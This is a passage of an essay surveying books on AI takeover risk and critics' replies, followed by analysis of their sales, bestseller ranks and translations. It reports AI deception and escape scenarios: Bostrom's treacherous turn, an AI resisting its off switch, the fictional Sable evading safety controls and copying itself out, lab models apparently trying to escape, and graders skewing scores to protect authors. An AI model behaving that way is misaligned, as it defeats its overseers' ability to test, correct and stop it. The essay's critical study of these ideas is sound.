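6. Human beings consist of useful matter, and they need a great deal more of it to live.

Bostrom concluded that the first superintelligence could easily cause human extinction, unless its makers had given it suitable goals before it became powerful.

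He expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If engineers put in steady effort and the difficulty stays the same, ability rises by the same amount each year. After the point Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so effort grows with ability, and ability doubles at regular intervals. But if the difficulty also doubles whenever ability does, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and ability again rises by the same amount each year.

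In a mostly admiring review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) collected doubts about this step. Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might block further progress, and remarked that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Bostrom did not need to refute these doubts, because he had accepted that the takeoff might be slow and claimed only that a fast one was likely enough to prepare for.

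The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea that one project could race ahead of the rest of the world and gain a decisive advantage. He thought "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate tools, so there is no single place to improve it. The usual reply is that small leads grow when progress accelerates. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, the journalist Robert Wright said that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes this view and thinks a lead of two or three months near the threshold could become a vast one (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). No laboratory has yet left its rivals far behind, which supports Hanson's view, but the reply concerns a stage that nobody has reached.

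Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever. People tend to resist this idea, called the orthogonality thesis, because they expect wisdom to come with intelligence. They assume that a machine clever enough to take over the world would notice that such goals were pointless. In reply, Bostrom used the example of a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays and so always prefers agony next Tuesday to a slight ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly without being able to grasp them.

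That reply works, but it only defends a claim about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom also thought that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to make than one with human-like values, and this claim has held up less well. Nobody has built a capable machine whose only goal is to calculate pi, while language models learn from human writing and discuss human values fluently, although that doesn't show that they hold those values.

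Instrumental convergence is plausible for an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future", in Bostrom's words. A program that translates a page and stops has no such goal, and critics have often asked why a superintelligence could not be like that. Defenders reply that customers pay for systems that carry out long projects on their own. Bostrom also listed exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. Other reasons can also outweigh an agent's reason to acquire resources. Most people would find more money useful but do not rob banks, partly because they would probably get caught. The thesis is therefore frightening only if the machine has the decisive advantage, so that nobody could catch it.

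The treacherous turn is Bostrom's objection to the obvious suggestion of testing a machine in a sealed laboratory before releasing it. He pointed out that friendly and unfriendly machines would both pass, since both would have reason to behave well in order to get out. A turn can also happen without a long deception. A machine whose goal is to make the project's sponsor happy might give him good advice and earn him money for years, then become clever enough to realise that electrodes in his brain would make him happier.

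Good behaviour can never count as evidence against Bostrom's premise that a machine would behave perfectly while weak and then strike suddenly. Taken strictly, the premise allows that some existing system is already hiding its intentions. Defenders can answer that researchers have evidence besides behaviour, such as a model's internal workings, and that early systems would be bad at hiding. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describes something like this in a podcast, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). He says that AI systems have already appeared to try to escape in laboratory tests, though he allows that they may have been playing a role. Machines that misbehave openly while weak do not fit Bostrom's premise, but researchers can study them.

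Most of the rest of *Superintelligence* is about what to do, and it is better at finding faults than at making plans. A machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips", as Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong put it. Even an "oracle" that only answers questions would be risky. Bostrom recommended that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and that it develop superintelligence only for the benefit of everyone. Brundage found the first recommendation hard to disagree with but complained that Bostrom said little about which technologies he meant or how anyone could slow them down in a competitive market.

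### What Tegmark, Russell and Ord changed

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, began *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which people use an AI to take over the world. A secret team inside a technology company builds an AI called Prometheus, which earns money from online piecework and then from films. It then runs news channels that change how people vote, until its owners control the world. The story shows that even a perfectly controlled superintelligence could give a few people total power, so aligning it with its makers' wishes would not be enough. Tegmark later retells the story with Prometheus breaking free. While Bostrom had mainly told readers what to avoid, Tegmark describes a dozen possible long-term outcomes, including a benevolent AI dictator and a zoo for the remaining humans, and asks readers which they would prefer.

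Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, returned to Wiener's worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). He blamed his own field's definition of success, under which a machine is intelligent if it achieves the objective engineers give it. He compared the engineers to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Even an order to fetch coffee, he argued, would give a robot a reason to disable its off switch, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were switched off.

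Russell proposed three principles instead. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from people's choices.

He showed with a small calculation why uncertainty helps. A robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. As far as Robbie knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If Robbie goes ahead, the average result is +10. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. But it can also propose the booking and let Harriet switch it off if she objects. There is a 40 percent chance that she switches it off, for a result of 0, and a 60 percent chance that she lets it continue, for an average result of +30. The expected result is 0.6 × 30 = +18. Robbie does best by letting Harriet control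 the switch, because she knows what the booking is worth to her and Robbie does not.

The advantage disappears when Robbie is sure that the booking is worthwhile. If it believes the booking is worth between +5 and +15, asking gains nothing, and if Harriet sometimes presses the switch by mistake, asking is worse than acting. A robot that is both certain and wrong would therefore ignore her. Russell answered that a machine should never become certain about something as complicated as human preferences. That is sensible, but nobody has shown how to make a large language model work this way, and people's preferences also conflict with each other. Still, unlike most takeover books, his gave general readers a design for a machine that would want its owner to be able to stop it.

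Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford and a colleague of Bostrom's, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years was 1 in 6. Unaligned AI accounted for most of this risk, at 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Ord started from roughly even odds, in line with expert opinion, that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century. His estimate for AI therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance that such machines would then take control of the future from humanity.

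Ord's figure for AI is a judgement, because there are no past takeovers from which to calculate it. He warned that each of his estimates might be three times too high or too low, so the range for AI runs from about 3 to 30 percent. Someone who thinks the low end is right could still agree with him that the risk deserves far more attention than it gets. Putting a number on the risk also let readers compare it with other dangers, which earlier books had left vague. Ord ranked machines as the greatest risk, whereas Rees had treated them as a minor concern compared with disease.

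In *Novacene* (2019), published when he was 99, the British scientist James Lovelock still held the older hope that machines would be humanity's heirs. He expected electronic beings to think about 10,000 times faster than people and to regard them roughly as people regard plants. He was not worried, because both need a cool planet and would share an interest in keeping it that way. This gives the machines a reason to look after the climate, but it is less clear why they would need people to do so.

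### Grown rather than designed

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, is the most direct account of machines seizing control. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, every human being will die. They do not predict when it will arrive. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), critics who say they constantly hear that their own work will destroy the world, called the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

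The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with how companies make AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and can read it. To make a language model, they arrange billions of numbers in a repeating structure and run a procedure that uses trillions of words of text to adjust the numbers until the output is good. They understand the procedure, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and work out how the result will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". In the podcast with Bateman, Soares compares this to breeding animals, where a breeder can know all about the pens and very little about the DNA.

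The authors then argue that systems trained to succeed will come to want things, but only in the sense that the chess program Stockfish wants to win, because it defends its pieces and lays traps. A system may not want what its trainers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and it produced people who crave ice cream, which did not exist at the time. Training an AI to be helpful may likewise produce strange tastes that appear only when it has new options.

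Such a system could kill people without hating them, just as the builders of a skyscraper have nothing against the ants on the site. More energy and matter help with almost any goal, and a machine that used up the oxygen or filled the planet with hot factories would kill people as a side effect. The authors compare human resistance to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable. It gets round its safety controls, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It gains access to biological laboratories and releases a virus that seems mild but causes many kinds of cancer, so that people turn to AI for cures. After making itself far more intelligent, it builds microscopic factories, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space. The authors insist the story is an example and not a forecast.

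They propose an international treaty that would monitor most of the world's advanced chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. They suggest limiting anyone outside the monitoring system to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024, and they would accept military force against a country that built a forbidden data centre. No earlier book on the subject with a comparable audience had called for such drastic government action.

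### The objections, and the authors' replies

Most reviewers accepted that a true superintelligence with hostile or indifferent goals would win. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by someone who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, compares human plans for trapping such a machine to a cookie raid by a crowd of five-year-olds. It objects that the book barely defends its assumption that nobody could build a system that is superb at answering questions but has no long-term goals. Many people who are relaxed about AI picture a much better ChatGPT, and the book gives them little reason to change their minds.

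The authors reply that success at long tasks involves something like wanting, and that companies are deliberately building AI agents, which pursue goals on their own. The second point would make the danger real even if the first were wrong. *Book Review*, a newsletter review, objects that the authors never prove the link between ability and wanting, but it also reports some evidence against this objection. Anthropic had AI models grade transcripts. When the models learned that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, they gave good grades about 74 percent of the time. When a good grade would bring punishment, they gave good grades 3 percent of the time. The models seem to have been protecting the author, which looks like a preference of their own.

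Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubted the comparison with evolution because no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to check progress or added clever tests, whereas AI companies do all of this. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that seeing a problem is different from being able to fix it, and that a failure in deployment may be the last one. They liken aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe, running a nuclear reactor and defending a computer network, where small errors have severe consequences. Kraus replied that these are only more analogies and that others suggest the opposite, such as the contrast between nuclear weapons, which came from explosives, and AI, which so far has come mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

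*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones. This seems too strong, because people often check work they could not have produced, and a system might contribute useful pieces without solving the whole problem. But a safety method is hard to check if its flaws show up only in a more powerful system.

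Sable's long run of luck also drew criticism. Kraus went through the story and found places where a sensible precaution would have stopped the machine, such as tighter security for the model or cheaper AI systems reading its messages. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to oppose Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these agents to collude, since nobody would know how to keep any of them on humanity's side. On precautions, Soares recalls that people used to assure him nobody would ever connect a powerful AI to the internet, and then companies did so as soon as they could.

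In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, while its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful regulation of AI. Kraus thought it implausible that society would reach that point without acting, because job losses, deepfake scams or bioterrorism might alarm the public first. The authors reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus answered that such a sweeping claim would need its own book.

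Many AI safety researchers disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about this gradual path. Buck Shlegeris, whose research group studies how to control untrustworthy AI, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the years before superintelligence will offer many chances to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that methods tested on AI systems too weak to kill anyone may fail on the first system that can, just as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars. How much this matters depends on how sudden the change is. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a critic grants that their case may be plausible without a radical break in AI progress but can't see how it could be certain.

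Soares believes there may be such a break, because a chimpanzee's brain is not so different from a person's, but only people build rockets. Yet he told Bateman that nobody knows where the corresponding thresholds for machines are, "if they're there at all". That position is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than the book's title.

The book is easiest to attack for its confidence. Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of dying because of AI. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) noted that he had also expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a serial doom-monger may still be right. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the authors differently, arguing that few people could be more than 90 percent sure that everything will go well, and that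 a 10 percent chance of ruin is bad enough. The philosopher William MacAskill replied, correctly, that this is a different claim from the book's. The smaller claim would still justify a great deal of caution, but perhaps not a worldwide ban, since at 10 percent the choice depends on what else might reduce the risk and on the drawbacks of a ban.

Reviewers also criticized the writing. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but much less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense. The reviewer at The Argument called it the most frustrating book in years, because it was so important but left readers to reconstruct half the argument themselves.

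### Human power at the centre

Other recent bestsellers focus more on what people might do with AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a British co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar. He feared that cheap AI and synthetic biology would let a handful of people do damage that once took an army, and that frightened governments would respond with total surveillance. He called keeping such technologies in check "containment" and admitted that it had almost never worked. He considered the debate about an intelligence explosion a red herring. His ten steps towards containment include audits, treaties and using the few firms that make advanced chips to slow development. He also wanted more critics to become builders. This view suited his interests, since he was running an AI company at the time, but it may still be right.

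In *Nexus* (2024), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari described AI as the first information technology that can make decisions. He contrasted the printing press, which cannot choose what to print, with Facebook's algorithms, which chose what people in Myanmar saw in 2016 and 2017. The company had set the algorithms to increase engagement, and they learned to promote hatred of the Rohingya minority because it did so. Harari thought dictators were especially vulnerable, because a machine that filters everything a ruler reads has only one person to manipulate. He wanted stronger institutions for detecting and correcting mistakes, and a ban on software that poses as human.

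Harari often calls AI an alien intelligence. The phrase is memorable but slightly misleading, since his best example is an American company whose managers chose the system's goal. Like Lem's and Weizenbaum's books, *Nexus* mostly describes people letting systems they do not understand make decisions for them.

Robert Wright's *The God Test* came out in June 2026. Wright, an American journalist, once dismissed the idea of an AI takeover and now finds it hard to rule out. He argues that companies competing for users train AI to have the traits users like, and users do not reliably reward honesty. People expect a friend or a lawyer to shade the truth at times and will want the same from an AI in that role. A review on the Bayesian Investor blog, *The God Test* (2026), agreed that this happens but found no clear reason to think it a greater danger than the one Yudkowsky describes. The danger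 may well be smaller, but it is easier to observe. OpenAI has repeatedly adjusted how much ChatGPT flatters people, trying to please them without convincing them that they are geniuses.

Wright wants AI development to slow down, and when companies object that regulation would slow them down, he calls that "a feature, not a bug". He particularly dislikes racing China. If both governments believe, rightly or wrongly, that the first superintelligence will confer total dominance, the one that is behind has a reason to attack before the other finishes, and both have nuclear weapons. He proposes international governance that is as decentralised as possible. He also thinks people need to get better at seeing things from their rivals' point of view, and recommends meditation as one way to learn.

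Reviewers preferred Wright's account of the problem to his proposed solution. Publishers Weekly called *The God Test* "intriguing but unconvincing". The New Republic's reviewer shared Wright's hopes for international institutions but rejected his view that evolution has been heading towards minds like ours, and remarked that 80 years of nuclear threat had not made people wiser or more cooperative. This is slightly unfair, because the threat did lead to arms control treaties. Governments reached those treaties through hard bargaining while remaining enemies, which offers some reassurance to anyone who thinks Wright asks too much of human nature.

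### Books that reject the takeover story

*AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mainly about software that does not work. They separate generative AI, which produces text and images and is often useful, from predictive AI, which is supposed to predict what individuals will do. In one of their examples, a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients died less often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger.

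Narayanan and Kapoor devote a chapter to takeover and find the case weak. They argue that computing has become more general step by step, so people should expect more steps rather than a sudden leap to an all-powerful machine. They also doubt that a machine could be shrewd enough to conquer the world yet so lacking in common sense that it takes an order literally. This is a good objection to Wiener's monkey's paw but a poor one to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose machine understands its makers perfectly well and pursues something else. Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice, which would be useful whoever is right about takeover, is to defend the things that a hostile person or machine would attack, for example by improving cybersecurity and the screening of dangerous biological materials.

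*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, describes "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term and chatbots as machines that produce plausible text without understanding it. Bender and Hanna argue that people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction both overestimate the technology. They recommend ridicule, collective bargaining, regulation and, often, refusing to use AI products.

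The book's claims about AI's abilities have not held up. Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Wright, recalls that Bender and Hanna kept insisting on Wright's podcast that AI does nothing helpful. By June 2026, as Wright told Rozenshtein, AI had proved theorems that no human mathematician had been able to prove and was finding security flaws far beyond what people could find. The book's argument about money and power has held up better because it does not depend on AI being useless.

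That argument includes the charge, which Whittaker and Zuboff also make, that takeover talk distracts from present harms. On this view, executives like to talk about the end of the world because it makes their product sound powerful and draws attention away from surveillance, low-paid data workers and biased decisions. Virginia Dignum, in a passage quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *The AI Paradox* (2025), wants people to worry instead about those who "develop, own and deploy" AI. In *AI and the New Fascism*, Rainer Mühlhoff argues that speculation about AI salvation hides exploitation. His book won a German prize for political books, according to Literal's *AI and the New Fascism*. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

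The charge fits some executives better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty to shut down the industry's most ambitious projects. Some sympathisers have urged the pair to talk instead about job losses, deepfakes or terrorists with chatbots, as an easier way to build support for regulation. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons for refusing: people notice when someone is hiding what he really thinks, politicians take the blunt version better than these sympathisers expect, solving the smaller problems would not stop superintelligence, and there may be no time to lead people gently from one issue to the next.

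His third reason also supports his critics, because a ban on superintelligence would leave biased software and surveillance in place. Critics therefore have a fair reason to want their own campaign, but this does not show that his campaign weakens theirs. The distraction charge assumes that people have a fixed amount of attention, so that a reader who starts worrying about extinction worries less about surveillance. A reader might just as easily become more suspicious of AI companies in general. Neither side's books contain evidence about which effect occurs.

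Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026) includes "existing harm or existential threat" in a list of false alternatives. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, came out the same year. *Smarter Than Us*, a warning by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks made today's systems possible, was still on pre-order from Penguin Random House in October 2026.

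### Framing, cause and remedy by book

| Book | Framing | Cause of the danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Century* (2003) | Machines as one risk among many | Powerful technology in careless or hostile hands | Caution in risky research |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Succession by merger | A hostile superintelligence, if one appears | A free society that passes on its values |
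| *Our Final Invention* (2013) | Seizure | A self-improving machine that protects itself | Public debate and safety rules in advance |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Seizure | A fast takeoff by a machine with the wrong goal | Solve the control problem first |
| *Life 3.0* (2017) | Seizure, among other futures | Machines or their owners gaining total power | Safety research and a public choice of futures |
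| *Human Compatible* (2019) | Literal-instruction | Machines that pursue fixed objectives | Machines that stay unsure what people want |
| *Novacene* (2019) | Succession | Faster electronic minds | None needed |
| *The Precipice* (2020) | Seizure | Unaligned AI, at 1 in 10 this century | Make reducing existential risk a global priority |
| *The Coming Wave* (2023) | Human misuse | Cheap, powerful tools that spread to everyone | Containment in ten steps |
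| *AI Snake Oil* (2024) | Rejects takeover | Faulty software and the people who buy it | Regulation and stronger defences |
| *Nexus* (2024) | Dependence | Algorithms that make decisions nobody checks | Institutions that correct their own mistakes |
| *The AI Con* (2025) | Rejects takeover | Companies that profit from hype | Refusal, ridicule, unions and regulation |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Seizure | AI that companies grow without understanding it | A worldwide halt by treaty |
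| *The God Test* (2026) | Seizure, with human rivalry behind it | Competition that favours deceptive, independent AI | Slower development and global governance |

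## How far the books travelled: sales, translations and citations

Publishers rarely disclose sales figures, so most public ones come from people with a reason to want them to look large. The main source for Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is *AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford, his employer at the time, submitted to a government assessment in 2021. *AI* reports over 250,000 copies sold, translations into 31 languages and an online audience of over 7 million people.

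### What Oxford counted

The assessment was the Research Excellence Framework, which British funding bodies use to decide how to divide about £2 billion a year among universities. Panels grade each department's publications, research environment and "impact", meaning the effect of its research outside academia. In the 2021 round, impact made up a quarter of the grade. Departments write their own impact case studies, which run to a few pages, and they gain nothing by saying that a change might have happened without their research. Oxford's philosophers submitted a case study about Bostrom and his colleagues.

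That is a reason to be careful with the claims about cause, but the sales figure is probably sound. The university had to be ready for an audit, and it could easily have asked the book's publisher, Oxford University Press, which is part of the university. Still, the case study's listed sources include no sales statement or list of editions, so we have neither the names of the 31 languages nor the dates of the translations.

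Oxford's audience figure of 7 million people is less reliable. By October 2020, Bostrom's 2015 TED talk had over 4.8 million views on TED's website and over 2.2 million on YouTube. These add up to 7 million, so Oxford appears to have counted views as people. The total counts anyone who watched on both sites twice and includes people who stopped after a minute. It also leaves out people who read about the book in *The New Yorker* or saw Bostrom interviewed on the BBC. The number of people who had come across some version of his argument by 2020 could be well below or well above 7 million.

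Oxford also reported that "dozens of people" had said in public that the book changed how they saw the risk from AI. One of them wanted to switch careers and work on the control problem. A few dozen people among 250,000 buyers are evidence that the book can persuade someone, but they don't show how often it does. Oxford also claims in the case study that the book affected a large American funder and British parliamentary committees, which needs a different kind of evidence.

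### A quarter of a million copies

*Superintelligence* sold 250,000 copies worldwide. If a different American adult had read each copy, those readers would have made up about 0.09 percent of the country's 265 million adults. The real share was smaller, because some copies were sold in other countries.

The talk had 28 views for every copy of the book sold. If each view had come from a different American adult, the talk would have reached 2.6 percent of the country's adults. Even if all of them had gone from unworried to worried, the change would have been within an ordinary poll's margin of error. To move national opinion by three points, about 8 million Americans would have to change their minds, 32 times the number of copies sold.

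Any large effect of *Superintelligence* on the public must therefore have come mostly through journalists, teachers, film-makers and others who passed its argument on, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether they did.

If one in 100 of the book's 250,000 buyers worked in AI research, that would be 2,500 researchers, about as many people as attended NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in the year the book came out. The one in 100 is a guess, but it illustrates how a book with too few readers to register in a national poll could still be familiar to much of a research field.

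Sales figures also don't measure how many people read a book. In 2014 the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg proposed a rough measure in *The Wall Street Journal*. He took the five passages that Kindle readers had highlighted most in a book, averaged their page numbers and divided by the book's length. A low score suggests that many readers gave up early, since the highlights should be spread throughout a book that people finish. Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* scored 6.6 percent and Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* 2.4 percent. Ellenberg offered this as entertainment, and people may highlight more at the beginning anyway. But *Superintelligence* is also long and difficult, and most of its buyers probably didn't reach the last chapter. On the other hand, library and borrowed copies can each have several readers.

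### What a place on the bestseller list means

Oxford called *Superintelligence* a *New York Times* bestseller. The newspaper publishes many lists, and the book ranked 17th on the monthly list of science books for August 2014. Publishers have used the same label for Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave*. A book with this label sold well for a while compared with others in its category, which can mean a few thousand copies or a few hundred thousand.

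*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an unusually good case for judging how much the label "New York Times bestseller" meant. The book was published in the United States on 16 September 2025. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), an unofficial archive of the newspaper's lists, shows it entering at number eight on the list dated 5 October. A week later it had dropped out of the hardcover top 15, as LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) shows. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* (the initials are the book's), puts it at number seven on the separate list for combined print and e-book sales. The authors' Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the higher rank in its year-end appeal for donations, MIRI (2025).

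*The New York Times* prints ranks without sales figures. The trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* prints sales figures from Circana BookScan, which collects them from most American sellers of print books. *Publishers Weekly*'s *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) lists the copies sold in the week that ended on 27 September, which can be compared with the *Times* ranks for that week.

| Book | Place on the *New York Times* list | Hardcovers sold that week |
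|---|---|---|
| *107 Days*, Kamala Harris | 1 | 170,124 |
| *Poems & Prayers*, Matthew McConaughey | 2 | 32,348 |
| *The Book of Sheen*, Charlie Sheen | 7 | 7,562 |
| *History Matters*, David McCullough | 10 | 5,988 |
| *Against the Machine*, Paul Kingsnorth | 11 | 4,181 |
| *Stories From a Stranger*, Hunter Prosper | 14 | 3,922 |

Sales fall steeply below the first few places. Harris sold more copies in one week than Bostrom sold in an average four-year period, and the book in 14th place sold fewer than 4,000.

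Yudkowsky and Soares's book sold something like 4,000 to 9,000 hardcovers in its launch week, which was its best and came just before this one. It was not among that week's ten bestselling nonfiction hardcovers in Publishers Weekly (2025), so it must have sold fewer copies than McCullough's book, which came ninth. McCullough's book sold at most 9,217 copies that week, because it had sold 15,205 by the end of the following week, 5,988 of them during that following week. Going by the table, eighth place on the newspaper's list probably took at least 4,000 sales. In its second week, Yudkowsky and Soares's book was not among the 25 bestselling new hardcovers, the last of which sold 3,694 copies.

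A book could be eighth on *The New York Times* list and outside the top ten in *Publishers Weekly* mostly because the *Times* ranks cookbooks, diet books and self-help separately. These took up five of the ten places on the *Publishers Weekly* list that week.

These estimates leave out e-books, audiobooks, the British edition and everything sold after September. Audiobook sales could be substantial, since Audible put the book on its best-of-the-year list. MIRI gave ranks, prizes and reviews in its appeal but no sales total. A drop that fast is typical of a book with many pre-orders, because shops count those in the week of release. Supporters on LessWrong said they had "tried really hard" to get the book onto the bestseller list. One wondered what the rank signified, given how few Amazon reviews the book had. Another replied that bookshops pay attention to the list when deciding what to stock.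 A rank can therefore bring in readers who had nothing to do with the campaign, but it partly measures how well organised the first buyers were.

MIRI never expected the book to make money. It told donors that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned, and in 2026 it gave away 1,000 e-book copies. MIRI wanted the book to give journalists a reason to invite its authors on air. It said that the two men's interviews and other appearances had received "millions" of views, which is easy to believe, since the programmes included Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's. MIRI also thought that the phrase "grown, not crafted" was becoming part of the public discussion, but this rests mostly on the impressions of people who wanted it to be true and who spend their days talking about the book.

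Film may have carried the subject further. *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which Yudkowsky appears, sold around 80,000 cinema tickets in its first ten days in March 2026, according to its makers, as cited in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). That is probably several times what the hardcover sold in its first ten days. MIRI's only part in making the film was the interviews with two of its staff, and it admitted that the film had not reached a "critical mass" either.

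Other authors started with a much larger readership. Yuval Noah Harari's books have sold more than 45 million copies in 65 languages, by his own count. Most of those are copies of *Sapiens*, but many people with no interest in AI safety would have bought *Nexus* simply because he wrote it. Harari describes people depending on algorithms that nobody checks. Quite possibly, more general readers in the 2020s read about that danger in a book than about a machine that seizes power. Stanisław Lem's books have also sold in the tens of millions, but these were mainly novels such as *Solaris*, so the total is little evidence of how well *Summa Technologiae* sold.

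No book warning of AI takeover has sold nearly as many copies as the biggest nonfiction bestsellers. Mel Robbins's self-help book *The Let Them Theory* sold 2.2 million hardcovers in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. In the week the table covers, it sold 41,667 copies, about as many as *Superintelligence* sold worldwide in an average year. Americans bought 163.5 million print books of all kinds in the first three months of 2026, a rate of 250,000 in under four hours, according to Publishers Weekly's *First Quarter Print Sales Fell 3.1%* (2026).

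### Translations, and where the records stop

The obvious place to look up translations is the Index Translationum, a catalogue of translated books that UNESCO kept for decades. National libraries sent in lists of the translations published in their countries. *UNESCO marks anniversary of translation index* (UN News, 2007) reported that the online version then had about 1.7 million entries from some 130 countries. The online version covers translations from 1979 onwards, and earlier ones are in printed volumes.

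The catalogue then stopped without any announcement. According to Translation Patterns' *Data about translation flows*, an essay by researchers who work with such records, only Monaco and Qatar have entries processed for 2011. The last year processed is 2010 for nine countries, 2009 for 29, and before 2009 for about half of the countries.

The database ends too early to include any translations of Bostrom, Tegmark or Yudkowsky and Soares. Its online records cover the years when Hans Moravec and the earlier Kurzweil were translated, but the first translations of Norbert Wiener, Hannes Alfvén and Lem's *Summa* are mostly in the printed volumes. Anyone who compared totals in the database would wrongly conclude that Kurzweil had been translated and Bostrom had not.

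The entries also count editions, so a print run of 100 copies that never reached a shop counts the same as a paperback run of 100,000. Translation Patterns explains that researchers would prefer sales figures, but these are corporate property. Similarly, the publication of *Superintelligence* in 31 languages shows that publishers in many countries expected to find buyers, but not how many they found.

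Edition dates have to come from publishers and library catalogues. The table gives a selection for each author, and most of the books have also appeared in other languages.

| Book | First published | Some later editions |
|---|---|---|
| *God and Golem, Inc.* (Wiener) | English, 1964 | German 1965, Russian 1966, Italian 1967, French 2000 |
| *Summa Technologiae* (Lem) | Polish, 1964 | Russian 1968, German 1976, English 2013 |
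| *The Tale of the Big Computer* (Alfvén) | Swedish, 1966 | English 1968, German 1970 |
| *Mind Children* (Moravec) | English, 1988 | German 1990, French 1992 |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil) | English, 2005 | Japanese 2007, Chinese 2011, German 2013 |
| *Superintelligence* (Bostrom) | English, 2014 | German 2014, Chinese 2015, Korean 2017, Japanese 2017 |
| *Life 3.0* (Tegmark) | English, 2017 | German 2017, Chinese 2018, French 2018 |
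| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares) | English, 2025 | Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean by June 2026 |

The dates in the last row come from MIRI, the authors' institute. In mid-March 2026, MIRI (2026) reported that Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions were on sale and that Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions were due within five weeks. In June it added Korean to the list and expected German and Mandarin editions later in the year. Seven languages in nine months is quick for a book that spent one week on the hardcover list.

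Lem's *Summa Technologiae* had the longest translation delay. A Soviet edition came out four years after the Polish original and a West German one after twelve, but the first complete English translation took 49 years. By then James Barrat was publishing *Our Final Invention*, and Bostrom had already set out most of his argument in papers. Lem's fiction reached English readers sooner, with *Golem XIV* appearing in 1984, three years after the Polish edition.

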